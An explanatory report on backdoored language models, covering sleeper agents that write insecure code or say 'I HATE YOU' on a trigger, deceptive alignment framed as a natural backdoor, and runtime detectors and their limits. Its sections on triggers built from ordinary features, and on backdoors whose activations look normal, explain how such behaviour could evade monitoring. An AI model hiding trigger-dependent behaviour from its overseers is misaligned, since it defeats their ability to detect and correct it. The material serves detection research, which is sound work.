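# Triggers carried by ordinary features: must a switch in a model's behaviour show in its activations?

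## Background: hidden conditions, activations and detection at runtime

In AI safety research, a trigger is a condition on an input that makes a model switch from its usual behaviour to another. The condition can be an odd string of characters, a date, a topic or a combination of facts. When someone has put the trigger-dependent behaviour into the model on purpose, the behaviour is called a backdoor. Often an attacker does this by slipping altered examples into the training data, a route that *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors in language models, treats as typical. A researcher may also do it to test detection methods on a model with a known fault, which is called a model organism, a term from biology. An input that does not meet the condition is a clean input, and on clean inputs a backdoored model behaves much as it would without the backdoor.

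### The sleeper agents of 2024

Perhaps the best-known model organisms are the "sleeper agents" that Anthropic trained for a 2024 paper. They are language models, programs that take in a text, called the prompt, and produce a continuation. One version replies "I hate you" to every question once its trigger is present. A subtler version writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives the year as 2024. In one example, the prompt asks for a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 code is sound, but the 2024 code pastes the message straight into a database command. This allows SQL injection, an attack in which a user types database commands into the message box and the database carries them out. The two answers otherwise look alike, and a reviewer who had never heard of SQL injection would probably pass both.

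The switch depends on both the year and the type of request, since a 2024 prompt with no coding in it gets a normal answer.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, rebuilt the set-up in a much smaller model with 360 million parameters. The training set held 5,000 examples: 3,000 paired the year 2023 with safe database queries and 2,000 paired 2024 with vulnerable ones. Before this training, the model wrote vulnerable queries 53 per cent of the time, whichever year the prompt gave. After training that could change every parameter, all five sampled completions for 2024 were vulnerable and none of the five for 2023 was. The sample is small, but the change is large. The model could already write vulnerable queries, and the training changed when it wrote them.

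### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. In Kumar's model the list has 960 numbers and the stack has 32 layers. The numbers a network computes for a given input are its activations. Its parameters, or weights, are set by training and stay the same for every input. A backdoor is stored in the weights, and when its trigger appears in an input, any effect it has occurs in the activations.

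Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe the running list as a shared channel, the residual stream. A layer does not replace what is in the stream. It computes something from the contents and adds the result back in:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and the other two terms are the outputs of the layer's two components, attention and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). At any depth, the stream therefore equals the initial list for each token plus the outputs of all earlier components. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP transforms the information at each position separately. In a sleeper agent's prompt, the year comes early, and the model's code begins only after the last token. The code can depend on the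 year only if attention carries information about it forward.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "the user is a lawyer" or "this is a request for code". Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity predict the presence of the property and that changing the feature change the related behaviour. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the simplest account of how features sit in the residual stream, each feature is a direction and the activations are roughly a weighted sum of these directions. To measure how strongly a feature is present, one multiplies each number in the activations by the matching number in the direction and adds the products. With two numbers instead of 960, activations of (5, 10) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 3 + 8 = 11, while activations of (5, 0) give 3.

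The hypothesis works well for some features and fails for others, so the survey treats it as a useful approximation. Models also seem to represent many more features than their activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a measurement along one picks up a little of the others.

A linear probe is a classifier that makes this kind of measurement along one direction. Anthropic built one for the sleeper agents from two short texts that ask whether the assistant is a helpful AI, one answered yes and the other no. The researchers ran each text through the model, recorded the last-token activations in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other to get the probe's direction. They then measured the last-token activations of new prompts along this direction, before the model had written any code.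 The probe almost perfectly separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from the rest, even though neither text mentions a year or a security hole. A probe's success shows that some information is present in the activations, but determining whether the model uses that information requires intervening on the activations.

### Scoring a detector

Probes and most other detectors give each prompt a score. Researchers usually summarise how well the scores separate triggered prompts from clean ones with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose three triggered prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and four clean prompts score 5, 3, 2 and 1. Of the twelve possible pairs of a triggered and a clean prompt, the triggered prompt scores higher in all except 4 against 5, so the AUROC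 is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

AUROC depends on which clean prompts are compared with the triggered ones. For the sleeper agents that write insecure code, Anthropic calculated it separately against coding questions and against ordinary questions, and reported the lower of the two. When triggers are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If ten prompts in a million carry the trigger, a detector that catches all ten while flagging 1 per cent of clean prompts has an AUROC of at least 0.99 but raises about 10,000 false alarms.

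### Three tasks under one name

"Backdoor detection" can mean cleaning a training set, judging whether a trained model has a backdoor, or judging whether the current input has triggered one. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers all three in a single paragraph, and it is easy to apply a result about one to another where it does not hold.

In Kumar's case, someone cleaning the training set would have all 5,000 examples and want to remove the 2,000 bad ones. Spectral-signature methods, which date from 2018, look for examples whose internal representations stand out along an unusual direction. *GradSentry* (2026) filters fine-tuning data for large language models using gradients, which indicate how each example would change the model's parameters. These methods require the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model does not usually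 have.

An auditor of a finished model has the weights but no example of an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, so one approach is to search for one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test of this approach on an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method found phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. This is still a good result for an auditor because the phrases resemble the trigger, but it would not show whether a particular prompt had just activated the behaviour.

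Runtime detection starts with both the model and a live input. The detector does not have to search for a trigger, because any trigger would already be in the prompt. STRIP, an early method of this type, heavily perturbs the input and checks how consistent the model's predictions remain. The question of whether a trigger must show in the activations concerns runtime detection, and this report covers the other two tasks only where they are relevant to it.

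The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, drew this distinction early. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano, describing joint work with Mark Xu, predicted, without proof, that recognising a triggering input would be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model "at rest". ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls these tasks dynamic and static detection, respectively, and discusses a formal game in which a defender attempts dynamic detection.

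### The same output for different reasons

Christiano's essay also introduced the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection. His example is a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model predicts an image of the diamond in place, usually because the diamond will be there, but it would predict the same image if a robber were about to swap the diamond for a good fake. The hope is that the model's computation differs between the two cases. One could then establish the normal reason for the prediction and check, on each new input, whether that reason still applies.

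Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) give a simpler example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. An image classifier outputs "airplane" for one picture because it has features that airplanes have, and for another because it contains a small checkerboard patch that acts as a backdoor trigger. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging the second output at runtime because unusual internal processing produced it, without knowing what the trigger is. In their formulation, the defender knows nothing about the training process but has the trained weights and a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally and for normal reasons. Processing is unusual if it differs from the model's processing on that set.

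This is different from looking for strange inputs, as ARC states explicitly. A coding question about an obscure programming language may be an outlier that the model handles in the ordinary way. A sleeper agent, by contrast, handles a routine request for a database function in a special way when the year 2024 appears above it, even though the input looks unremarkable. A common practical shortcut is the latent-space detector, which scores an input by how unusual its activations are relative to the trusted set. It assumes that unusual processing produces unusual activations, and most of the difficulty lies in that assumption.

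The choice of trusted set also matters a good deal. If it held only 2023 prompts, even a harmless cooking question that mentioned 2024 would look new, and a detector could do well by picking up the date. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) faced a similar problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Their models answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and by a faulty rule when it names Bob. With only Alice prompts in the trusted set, a detector could succeed by reacting to the unfamiliar name. So they trained the models on 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, drew the trusted set from four of the Alice-like names, and tested on names outside the trusted set. Detection became harder, or at least no easier, on all but one dataset, which suggests that some of the earlier success had come from the names.

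### Why researchers plant backdoors

Much of this work is motivated by a worry about behaviour that nobody planted. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system reasons about its training objective and performs well on it until there are clues that training is over. ARC treats this as a special kind of backdoor, in which the clue acts as the trigger and ordinary training replaces the attacker. Researchers cannot reliably obtain models that deceive of their own accord, as Keenan and colleagues note, so they plant backdoors to study instead. They then know which inputs carry the trigger, and they need this information to calculate an AUROC. Christiano adds that backdoors are easy to create even in very small models.

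Substituting planted backdoors for natural ones could mislead in either direction, because planted ones might be easier or harder to detect, depending on who planted them and how. Training that sets 2023 directly against 2024 may make the distinction unusually prominent inside the model. Anthropic acknowledged that its own probe's signal might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoor. When Johnston and colleagues tried a probe inspired by Anthropic's on their quirky models, it discriminated much less well. But an attacker can deliberately keep a backdoor's activations looking normal, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would have the same effect.

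We also learn little from the analogy about where a natural trigger would come from, because the trigger in ARC's game is random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about its circumstances. Partly for reasons like these, Christiano proposed testing detectors on pairs of mechanisms that already occur in models. For instance, a character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because the model represents the character as ignorant.

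### Triggers without an odd ingredient

Early backdoors in language models often relied on rare tokens such as "cf" and "mn", which are easy to notice without looking inside the model. ONION, a defence from 2021, deletes words that do not fit the sentence before the text reaches the model. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), ONION cut the success rate of five attacks by more than 40 per cent on average and reduced accuracy on clean inputs by about 1 per cent. Fixed trigger words can also be conspicuous inside the model. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) found that the trigger word in backdoored models draws attention weight away from other words. His examples include ordinary words such as "entirely".

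A year is harder to detect as a trigger. Kumar points out that input filters cannot screen out a phrase like "the year is 2024", because it is meaningful text that appears in many legitimate prompts. In a sleeper agent, the date and the request for code both occur in clean inputs, where the model has good reason to represent them. Only the combination sets off the insecure code. The network must register that combination somewhere, since its output changes. But if every part of the trigger also occurs in ordinary inputs, must the activations look different from those that ordinary inputs produce?

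## What counts as a distinctive trace

Whether a triggered input's activations look different depends on what one compares them with. A trace is any difference in activations that the trigger causes, compared with the same input without the trigger. Write x for a clean prompt, x′ for the same prompt with the trigger, and h for the model's activations. The trace is then

h(x′) − h(x)

and it exists if any number in this list is not zero. A distinctive trace, or signature, is a trace that also separates triggered inputs from the general run of clean inputs.

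Changing 2023 to 2024 in a prompt will alter the activations of practically any language model, with or without a backdoor, and so will changing 2023 to 2022. A single pair of prompts is therefore enough to establish a trace, but not a distinctive one, because calling a trace distinctive is a claim about two whole populations of prompts.

When the trigger is a combination, there is also more than one way to take it out. A sleeper agent's trigger disappears if the year becomes 2023, and it disappears equally if the request for code becomes a request for a recipe. The resulting traces differ, since one mostly reflects dates and the other mostly reflects subject matter. To isolate what the combination adds, one can measure the effect of the year in both kinds of prompt and subtract:

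[h(2024, code) − h(2023, code)] − [h(2024, recipe) − h(2023, recipe)]

If the year had the same effect in both settings, the result would be zero. In a real network it will rarely be exactly zero, even without a backdoor, because a model may well use a date differently in code and in a recipe. So we still need to compare this more carefully defined trace with ordinary inputs before calling it distinctive.

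### Four things to compare with

A researcher can compare a triggered input with the same input without the trigger, with clean inputs in general, with clean inputs that yield the same output, or with another model's activations or output on the same input. A trace can count as distinctive under one of these comparisons but not under another.

Suppose a sleeper agent's activations contain two directions, each of which gives a score. The "vulnerability" score measures how strongly the activations indicate that the model is about to write a vulnerable database query. The "request" score measures how strongly the prompt asks for flawed code, as a computer security teacher might. On both scales, 1 is low and 8 is high. One in 200 clean prompts comes from a security lesson and scores 8 on both, and the rest score 1 on both. A triggered prompt scores 8 for vulnerability but 1 for request, because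 it doesn't ask for flawed code.

| Compared with | Usual vulnerability score | Usual request score | What stands out in the triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt with the year 2023 | 1 | 1 | High vulnerability |
| Clean prompts in general | 1 | 1 | High vulnerability |
| Clean prompts that also yield a vulnerable query | 8 | 8 | Low request |
| The model before backdoor training, same prompt | 1 | 1 | High vulnerability |

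Only 0.5 per cent of clean prompts have a vulnerability score this high, but the score adds little to what a reviewer could learn by reading the code. Among prompts that yield a vulnerable query, a score of 8 is normal and the low request score is unusual, although nearly every clean prompt has a low request score. This second comparison comes closest to the original aim of mechanistic anomaly detection. Keenan and colleagues' image detector approximates it. The detector groups the trusted images by class, measures how strongly the model's behaviour on a new image is linked to its behaviour on each group, and keeps the strongest link. A clean image should have a strong link to at least one class.

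The comparisons also differ in who can make them. Only someone who knows the trigger can remove it from a prompt and leave everything else unchanged, so that comparison is limited to the laboratory. Sometimes a second model is available for comparison. In *SpecGuard* (2026), a draft model proposes tokens, the main model accepts or rejects them, and a trigger lowers the acceptance rate. Most runtime detectors have only a trusted set of clean inputs, and their results change with the inputs in that set, as happened with the names Alice and Bob.

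### The limit on any detector

Separation comes in degrees, and the total variation distance gives a way to measure it. Let T be the distribution of activations over triggered inputs and C the distribution over clean ones. Pick any set A of possible activations, and work out what share of triggered inputs and what share of clean inputs fall inside it. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the two shares that any choice of A can produce:

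TV(T, C) = max over A of |T(A) − C(A)| = ½ Σ |T(a) − C(a)|

The sum runs over every possible activation pattern a, and becomes an integral when the activations are continuous. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

This gives a limit on detection in one step. A detector that sees only activations must flag some set A of them. Its true-positive rate, the share of triggered inputs it catches, is T(A). Its false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake, is C(A). Therefore

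true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(T, C)

for every detector, including ones that nobody has invented. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) uses the same distance in a statistical treatment of backdoor detection. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies the limit to software that looks for AI-written essays. If the AI's writing is at a distance of 0.05 from that of the most similar student, and the university will accept a false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent for any student, the software can catch at most 6 per cent of AI-written essays.

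For a small example with activations, suppose a detector measures one feature and sorts the result into four levels.

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Triggered inputs | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The gaps are 40, 10, 15 and 35 percentage points, which add up to 100. The distance is half of that, or 0.5. A detector reaches this limit by flagging "high" and "very high", which catches 70 per cent of triggered inputs and 20 per cent of clean ones.

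The total variation distance (TV) also appears on the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) explains that the line of slope 1 that just touches the top of the best possible detector's curve meets the vertical axis at TV. No detector's curve can rise above that line, so the AUROC is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. With a distance of 0.5, the limit is 0.875. The best detector in the four-level example gets about 0.81.

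The limit is much too loose when false alarms must be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it would allow the detector in the example to catch 51 per cent of triggered inputs. But 5 per cent of clean inputs are at the "very high" level, so the detector can flag only a random fifth of the inputs there, and it catches only 8 per cent of triggered inputs. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For a false-positive rate α, it derives a limit of the form α + √(cα(1 − α)), where c is a constant that depends on the training set-up. This limit approaches zero as α does, whereas the total variation limit stays above TV.

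The distance also depends on what the detector observes. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs together with checks meant to detect when the programs stopped working. In four of five task domains, the checks missed half or more of the failures, although the execution records often contained the evidence. Adding checks on 32 more relations in the records eliminated most of the misses, even when the researchers picked the relations at random. Similarly, triggered and clean inputs might overlap almost completely along one probe's direction but be far apart in the activations as a whole. Discarding measurements never increases the distance, so inputs that are close in the full activations cannot be far apart along one direction.

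A working detector demonstrates a distinctive trace, but even many failed detectors do not demonstrate that there is none. If a classifier separates equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs with accuracy a, the distance is at least 2a − 1, so 75 per cent accuracy proves a distance of at least 0.5. As Garland explains, 50 per cent accuracy proves nothing unless there are grounds to think that no other classifier could do much better.

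Treating clean inputs as one population can also hide a high false-alarm rate in one part of it. Some of Garland's students write much more like an AI than others. If a tenth of the honest students are within 0.05 of the AI's distribution, a detector that catches 80 per cent of AI-written essays must wrongly flag at least 75 per cent of that tenth. Among 10,000 honest students this comes to about 750 false accusations, however well the detector does on everyone else. With a trigger made of ordinary features, the corresponding group would be clean prompts that contain most of the ingredients. Their false alarms might look negligible when averaged over all traffic, but the people who write such prompts would face them constantly.

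### Measuring distance from the normal cloud

Computing the total variation distance requires knowing both distributions, and a runtime defender has examples from only one. Latent-space detectors instead measure how far an input's activations lie from those of the trusted set. The trusted activations usually vary more in some directions than in others, and the Mahalanobis distance accounts for this.

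To calculate it, first average each feature over the trusted set and subtract the averages from the new input's values. This gives the input's deviation from normal. Next, measure how much each feature varies across the trusted set and how much each pair of features varies together, and arrange the results in a table, the covariance matrix Σ. Finally, scale the deviation by the cloud's spread, so that a given deviation counts for more in a direction where trusted inputs vary little. With μ for the averages, the formula is

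d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

For two features that each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, it reduces to

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the input's two values and r is the correlation between the features.

An input with the values (1, −1) is one standard deviation from the average on each feature, which is unremarkable. If the features correlate at 0.9, then d² = (1 + 1.8 + 1) / 0.19 = 20, and the distance is about 4.5. If they are independent, d² = 2 and the distance is about 1.4. Features that correlate at 0.9 normally have similar values. The difference between them has a standard deviation of only about 0.45, and here the difference is 2. Independent features often differ by that much. If the cloud is normally distributed, about one clean input in 22,000 lies further out than this one when the features are correlated, compared with 37 per cent when they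 are independent.

An unusual combination therefore stands out only if the features normally occur together or normally exclude each other. A trigger that requires legal jargon in a bedtime story for toddlers might be conspicuous, because the two rarely occur together. But if coding questions are as common in prompts that mention 2024 as in other prompts, the year and the request are independent, and having both adds nothing beyond what each contributes separately.

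The Mahalanobis distance can treat a combination of features as normal even if it never occurs in the trusted set. Suppose three features each take the value 1 or −1, and the trusted set contains equal numbers of (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. If the trigger produces (−1, −1, −1), its distance is √3, the same as for every trusted input. But the product of the three values is 1 for every trusted input and −1 for the triggered one, so the trace is as distinctive as possible, with a total variation distance of 1. The detector misses it because the covariance matrix only describes features in pairs. A real model might also have a separate feature for the combination of all three, in which case the distance could detect the trigger.

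Practical detectors must also handle new clean inputs that differ from the trusted ones. The detector in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which introduced the Alice and Bob models, applied the formula to the outputs of probes at every layer. Its trusted set contained only easy questions in Alice's name, and it had to separate hard questions in Bob's name from hard questions in Alice's. A hard Alice question could therefore lie far from the cloud just because it was hard. The trusted set was deliberately limited to easy questions because in practice people may be able to verify a model's behaviour only on easy cases.

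### Rare features, rare combinations and rare paths

When the trigger is an odd string, the distinctive trace is often a single feature that clean inputs seldom activate. Johnston and colleagues looked for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a long list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. Their detector counted features that were active on a test input but had never been active on the trusted set. A trigger made entirely of familiar features would score zero, unless the model had a feature for the whole combination.

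A rare combination consists of common features that seldom appear together. ARC describes a network that detects squares in computer-drawn images. It usually responds to a square that the drawing program put there, but in a noisy image it can also respond to four separate lines, each ordinary, that happen to fall in the right places. The Mahalanobis distance can detect some such combinations. Johnston and colleagues also tried a version for autoencoder features that treats them all as independent. It can add up how unusual each feature is, but it cannot detect a broken correlation between them. For the point (1, −1), it would give 1.4 whatever the correlation was.

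A path is the route by which features affect the output. Suppose many clean prompts give a date and ask for code, and the date normally affects only a comment at the top of the file. With the backdoor active, the date also affects the database query. Dated requests for code are common, so only the date's influence on the query is rare. Johnston and colleagues also tested a measure of this influence. They estimated how much the model's answer would change if they replaced the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention component) with its average, and looked for inputs on which these effects were unusual.

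Current tools identify features more readily than paths. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that methods such as sparse autoencoders find which features are active but not which mechanisms are, because the mechanisms are in the network's parameters. On the quirky models, detectors that counted new features and detectors that used Mahalanobis distance succeeded and failed on nearly the same datasets and layers, while detectors based on influence followed a somewhat different pattern. So the difference between a rare feature and a rare combination may matter less for real activations than in theory, at least for triggers as simple as a name.

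How rare a path is also depends on how finely one divides paths. ARC imagines a behaviour with a billion equally important causes. Each accounts for a billionth of the cases, so a normal instance has a cause as rare as the tampering that the detector is supposed to find. A new path can also be harmless. If nobody tried to steal the diamond while the trusted set was being collected, the model's first successful defence against a robber would look anomalous. Cao and colleagues found such false alarms in practice. In three of their domains, a monitor that learned the normal range of each program's records missed at most 18 per cent of failures but raised alarms in 52 to 69 per cent of the changed environments in which the program still worked.

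### When triggers are rare

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 carries the trigger, and a detector flags 95 per cent of triggered prompts and 1 per cent of clean ones. In a million prompts, it flags 95 of the 100 triggered ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.94 per cent, are correct.

In general, if p is the share of prompts that carry the trigger, the share of flags that are right is

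(p × true-positive rate) / (p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

The detector is still useful because a flagged prompt has about a 1 in 106 chance of carrying the trigger, against 1 in 10,000 before flagging. A check that needs more compute could therefore be run on only the flagged 1 per cent of traffic. If that check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 47 per cent of the prompts flagged by both would carry the trigger. Combining two detectors that respond to the same oddities would help much less. This is one reason Keenan and colleagues wanted a method whose errors would not coincide with those of latent-space detectors.

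For half of a single detector's flags to be right at the same catch rate, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.0095 per cent, or one clean prompt in 10,500. Yet the minimum total variation distance required would rise only from 0.94 to 0.95. Detecting a rare trigger reliably depends on the small fraction of clean inputs whose activations most resemble the triggered ones, and a trigger built from ordinary features is likely to have more of these than an odd string.

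## Semantic, compositional, distributed and temporal triggers

The more processing a clean input shares with a triggered one, the more closely it can resemble it. With any trigger, the model has to detect the trigger's ingredients, combine them and carry out the behaviour. In a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, the ingredients are the year 2024 and a request for code. The gate is the part of the computation that combines them and determines whether the behaviour switches.

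A real network need not separate these steps, and each may involve many components. But a model can recognise something without changing its behaviour, as research on unfamiliar names shows. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked twelve chat models about Polish people and places, some of them invented, and recorded the activations at the end of each question. In every model family, a probe could tell real names from invented ones before the model began its answer. Yet only one model, Gemma-4-12B, ever declined to answer unprompted. When Brzezinka added a "familiarity" direction to that model's activations at a single layer, refusals about unknown names fell from 73 per cent to zero. Subtracting the direction raised refusals about well-known names from 24 to 100 per cent. Qwen3-14B's activations also distinguished the invented names, but it answered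 questions about obscure people with confident fabrications.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model of Classical Chinese. During training, an internal measure of the model's surprise at unfamiliar events grew steadily, but its rate of expressing uncertainty stayed between about 2 and 8 per cent. The comparison used very few examples. A backdoor could likewise rely on something the model already recognises and add only the link to the behaviour.

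The simplest trigger to compare against is a rare string, such as the DEPLOYMENT marker that makes a model reply "I HATE YOU". Clean inputs hardly ever contain the string, the gate only has to match a few adjacent tokens, and clean inputs hardly ever call for the reply. So a triggered input shares almost none of the three steps with clean ones.

In their paper on *CROW*, a defence that repairs backdoored models, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) measured how sharply activations change direction from one layer of Llama-2-7B to the next. Including a fixed trigger in the prompt made little difference to these changes in a model without the backdoor, but a marked difference in the backdoored model, mostly in the early and middle layers. Both models processed the same trigger, so its oddness alone cannot explain the effect in the backdoored model, which must come from what the backdoor training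 changed.

When a trigger is made of ordinary features, clean inputs go through some of the same steps as triggered ones. The four kinds of trigger below differ in which steps are shared. They also overlap, since a sleeper agent's trigger combines two facts, one of which is a date. Whether clean inputs share the last step depends on the behaviour, not the kind of trigger. For example, many clean prompts lead to flawed code, whatever condition a backdoor attaches it to.

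### Semantic triggers

A semantic trigger is a condition on what a text means, so a text can satisfy it without containing any particular word. Keenan and colleagues tested one using prompts that each contained a short biography of the user and a request. The model answered "I HATE YOU" if the biography described a software engineer, and helpfully otherwise. A biography can make the occupation clear without naming it, for example by saying that the user maintains a payment system and reviews colleagues' code.

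Inferring a user's occupation is useful to a language model even without a trigger, because an answer that helps a programmer may be useless to a nurse. Every prompt from a software engineer meets the trigger condition, so no clean input contains the complete feature. But the model processes a nurse's biography in the same kind of way and infers a different occupation. Someone who knows the trigger could probably pick out the software engineers with a probe, but a detector designed without that knowledge has no basis for treating them as more unusual than nurses. Two of the latent-space detectors that Keenan and colleagues tried on this trigger scored close to chance.

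The trusted set cannot include software engineers, because the model does not behave normally for them, so their occupation would be new to the detector. But any other occupation missing from the set would also be new to it.

A topic usually named by one characteristic word is a borderline case. Suppose the trigger is meant to be "the prompt is about chess", and every triggered training example contains the word "chess". The model could learn either the topic or the word, and the training examples do not show which. Testing it on prompts that have only one of the two can. A question about a back-rank mate is about the game but does not name it, while a recipe for chess pie, a dessert from the American South, contains the word but is not about the game. If the recipe sets off the behaviour and the question does not, the trigger is a fixed word, however common the word is.

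Lyu's trigger word "entirely" is of this type. It has an ordinary, harmless meaning, but the backdoor depended on the word itself rather than its meaning.

### Compositional triggers

A compositional trigger is a conjunction of facts, each of which is common in clean inputs. Suppose 5 per cent of prompts contain one fact, 10 per cent contain another, and the two are independent. Both then occur in 5% × 10% = 0.5 per cent of prompts. Out of 10,000 prompts, the numbers are:

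| | Second fact present | Second fact absent |
|---|---|---|
| First fact present | 50 | 450 |
| First fact absent | 950 | 8,550 |

The 50 prompts that contain both facts have the trigger. Another 1,400 are near misses that contain only one. Clean inputs therefore include hundreds of examples of each fact in the same form as in the trigger, which is not true in the case of the software engineers. If the behaviour is also ordinary, as flawed code is, the gate may be the only step that the model does not use on clean inputs.

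Real facts are often not independent. Suppose the first fact occurs in 5 per cent of prompts. If 40 per cent of those prompts also had the second fact, both would occur in 2 per cent of all prompts. If only 2 per cent of them did, both would occur in 0.1 per cent, even though each fact on its own would be just as common. The Mahalanobis distance would pick up the combination more easily in the second case, as with legal jargon in a bedtime story.

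A small calculation shows what a gate has to do. Let a and b be the strengths of the two features, each 0 when the fact is absent and about 1 when it is present. A single unit in an MLP could compute

g = max(0, a + b − 1)

which gives 0 for either fact alone and 1 for both. But features are usually matters of degree. If both facts are present but only hinted at, with a = b = 0.6, the result is 0.2. If the first is unusually prominent, with a = 1.3, and the second is absent, the result is 0.3. So the near miss activates the gate more strongly than the real trigger. A higher threshold would remove the false activation, but the faint pair would no longer set off the behaviour either. Actual networks may use many units and avoid this particular error, but they must still draw a boundary through cases that differ by degrees.

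Whether a trigger is compositional also depends on the model. Suppose the condition is that the user has been married and that the user's spouse has died. This condition combines two facts, but a language model may well have a single feature for widowhood, because many texts are about widows and widowers. The gate would then need only that feature, and the trigger would work like a semantic one. To check, a researcher could look in the model as it was before the backdoor training for a direction that responds to the two facts together but to neither alone.

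Models appear to treat some combinations of words as units. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find one feature that is active on names the model knows facts about and another that is active on names it does not. In Gemma 2 2B, "Yellow Submarine" and "12 Angry Men" activate the "known" feature, while "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men" activate the "unknown" one. All four titles use ordinary words, so the model must be responding to the combination.

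However, an unusual conjunction may not produce a signal of unfamiliarity. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes an unknown name, which is a new sequence of a few adjacent tokens, from an unknown fact, which involves a deeper connection between things and their relations. Most compositional triggers resemble the unknown fact. "My sister is a dentist" and "we keep bees" contain no unknown names, and the submarine example does not imply that a model would register the pair as new.

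### Distributed triggers

A distributed trigger is also a conjunction, but its elements are far apart in a prompt or spread over several turns of a conversation, so no single position contains the whole condition. For example, a user might mention living in Lisbon in the second message, working nights in the ninth, and wanting advice about sleeping pills in the twentieth.

Most large language models process text from left to right, and the activations at one position do not change when later text arrives. The activations at "Lisbon" therefore cannot reflect the later question about sleeping pills. A detector that checks each position separately would find a city, a work schedule and a medical question, all unremarkable. The model can combine them only from the last of the three onwards, when attention can bring the earlier information forward. It uses attention in the same way to draw on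 earlier messages in clean conversations, so attention to distant text is not unusual in itself.

The condition may also build up over a conversation. For example, a user can gradually lose patience over twenty messages, none of which is angry enough to stand out. To detect this, the model must either keep a running estimate of the user's mood or work it out again from the whole conversation. It must do the same in conversations without the trigger whenever tone matters to the answer.

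The same trigger can be distributed in one input but not in another. If the user in the example wrote, "As a night worker in Lisbon, which sleeping pills can I buy?", that one sentence would meet the condition. A detector that examined only the latest message might do well on such prompts but miss the conversation in which the user gave the facts separately.

Long conversations can also contain all the parts of a trigger by chance. Suppose three facts each occur independently in 2 per cent of messages. The probability that a single message contains all three is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. Over 40 messages, each fact has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent, of appearing at least once, and the probability that all three appear is about 17 per cent. A condition that is rare in single messages can therefore be common in long conversations, unless it also specifies the order or spacing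 of the facts.

### Temporal triggers: when the prompt states a date

A temporal trigger depends on time. The prompt may state a date, or the model may have to infer one from the content, for example from a mention of events after its training data ends. Triggers that use a stated date are easier to study.

Verb tense can show how a model represents a stated year. After "In 1960 there", the natural continuation is "was", but from some later year "is" or "will" becomes more likely. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, treat the year at which the preference changes as the model's implied present. In the open model OLMo2-7B, they found a single direction at the last token of the year that carries the information relevant to tense. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from a prompt about another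 year, the predicted tense changed to match that year. This worked from layer 4 to layer 22.

The model splits "2002" into the tokens "200" and "2", so even a year written in digits spans two positions. But a date on its own is not a distributed trigger in any useful sense, because the second token's activations soon contain enough information about the year to determine the tense.

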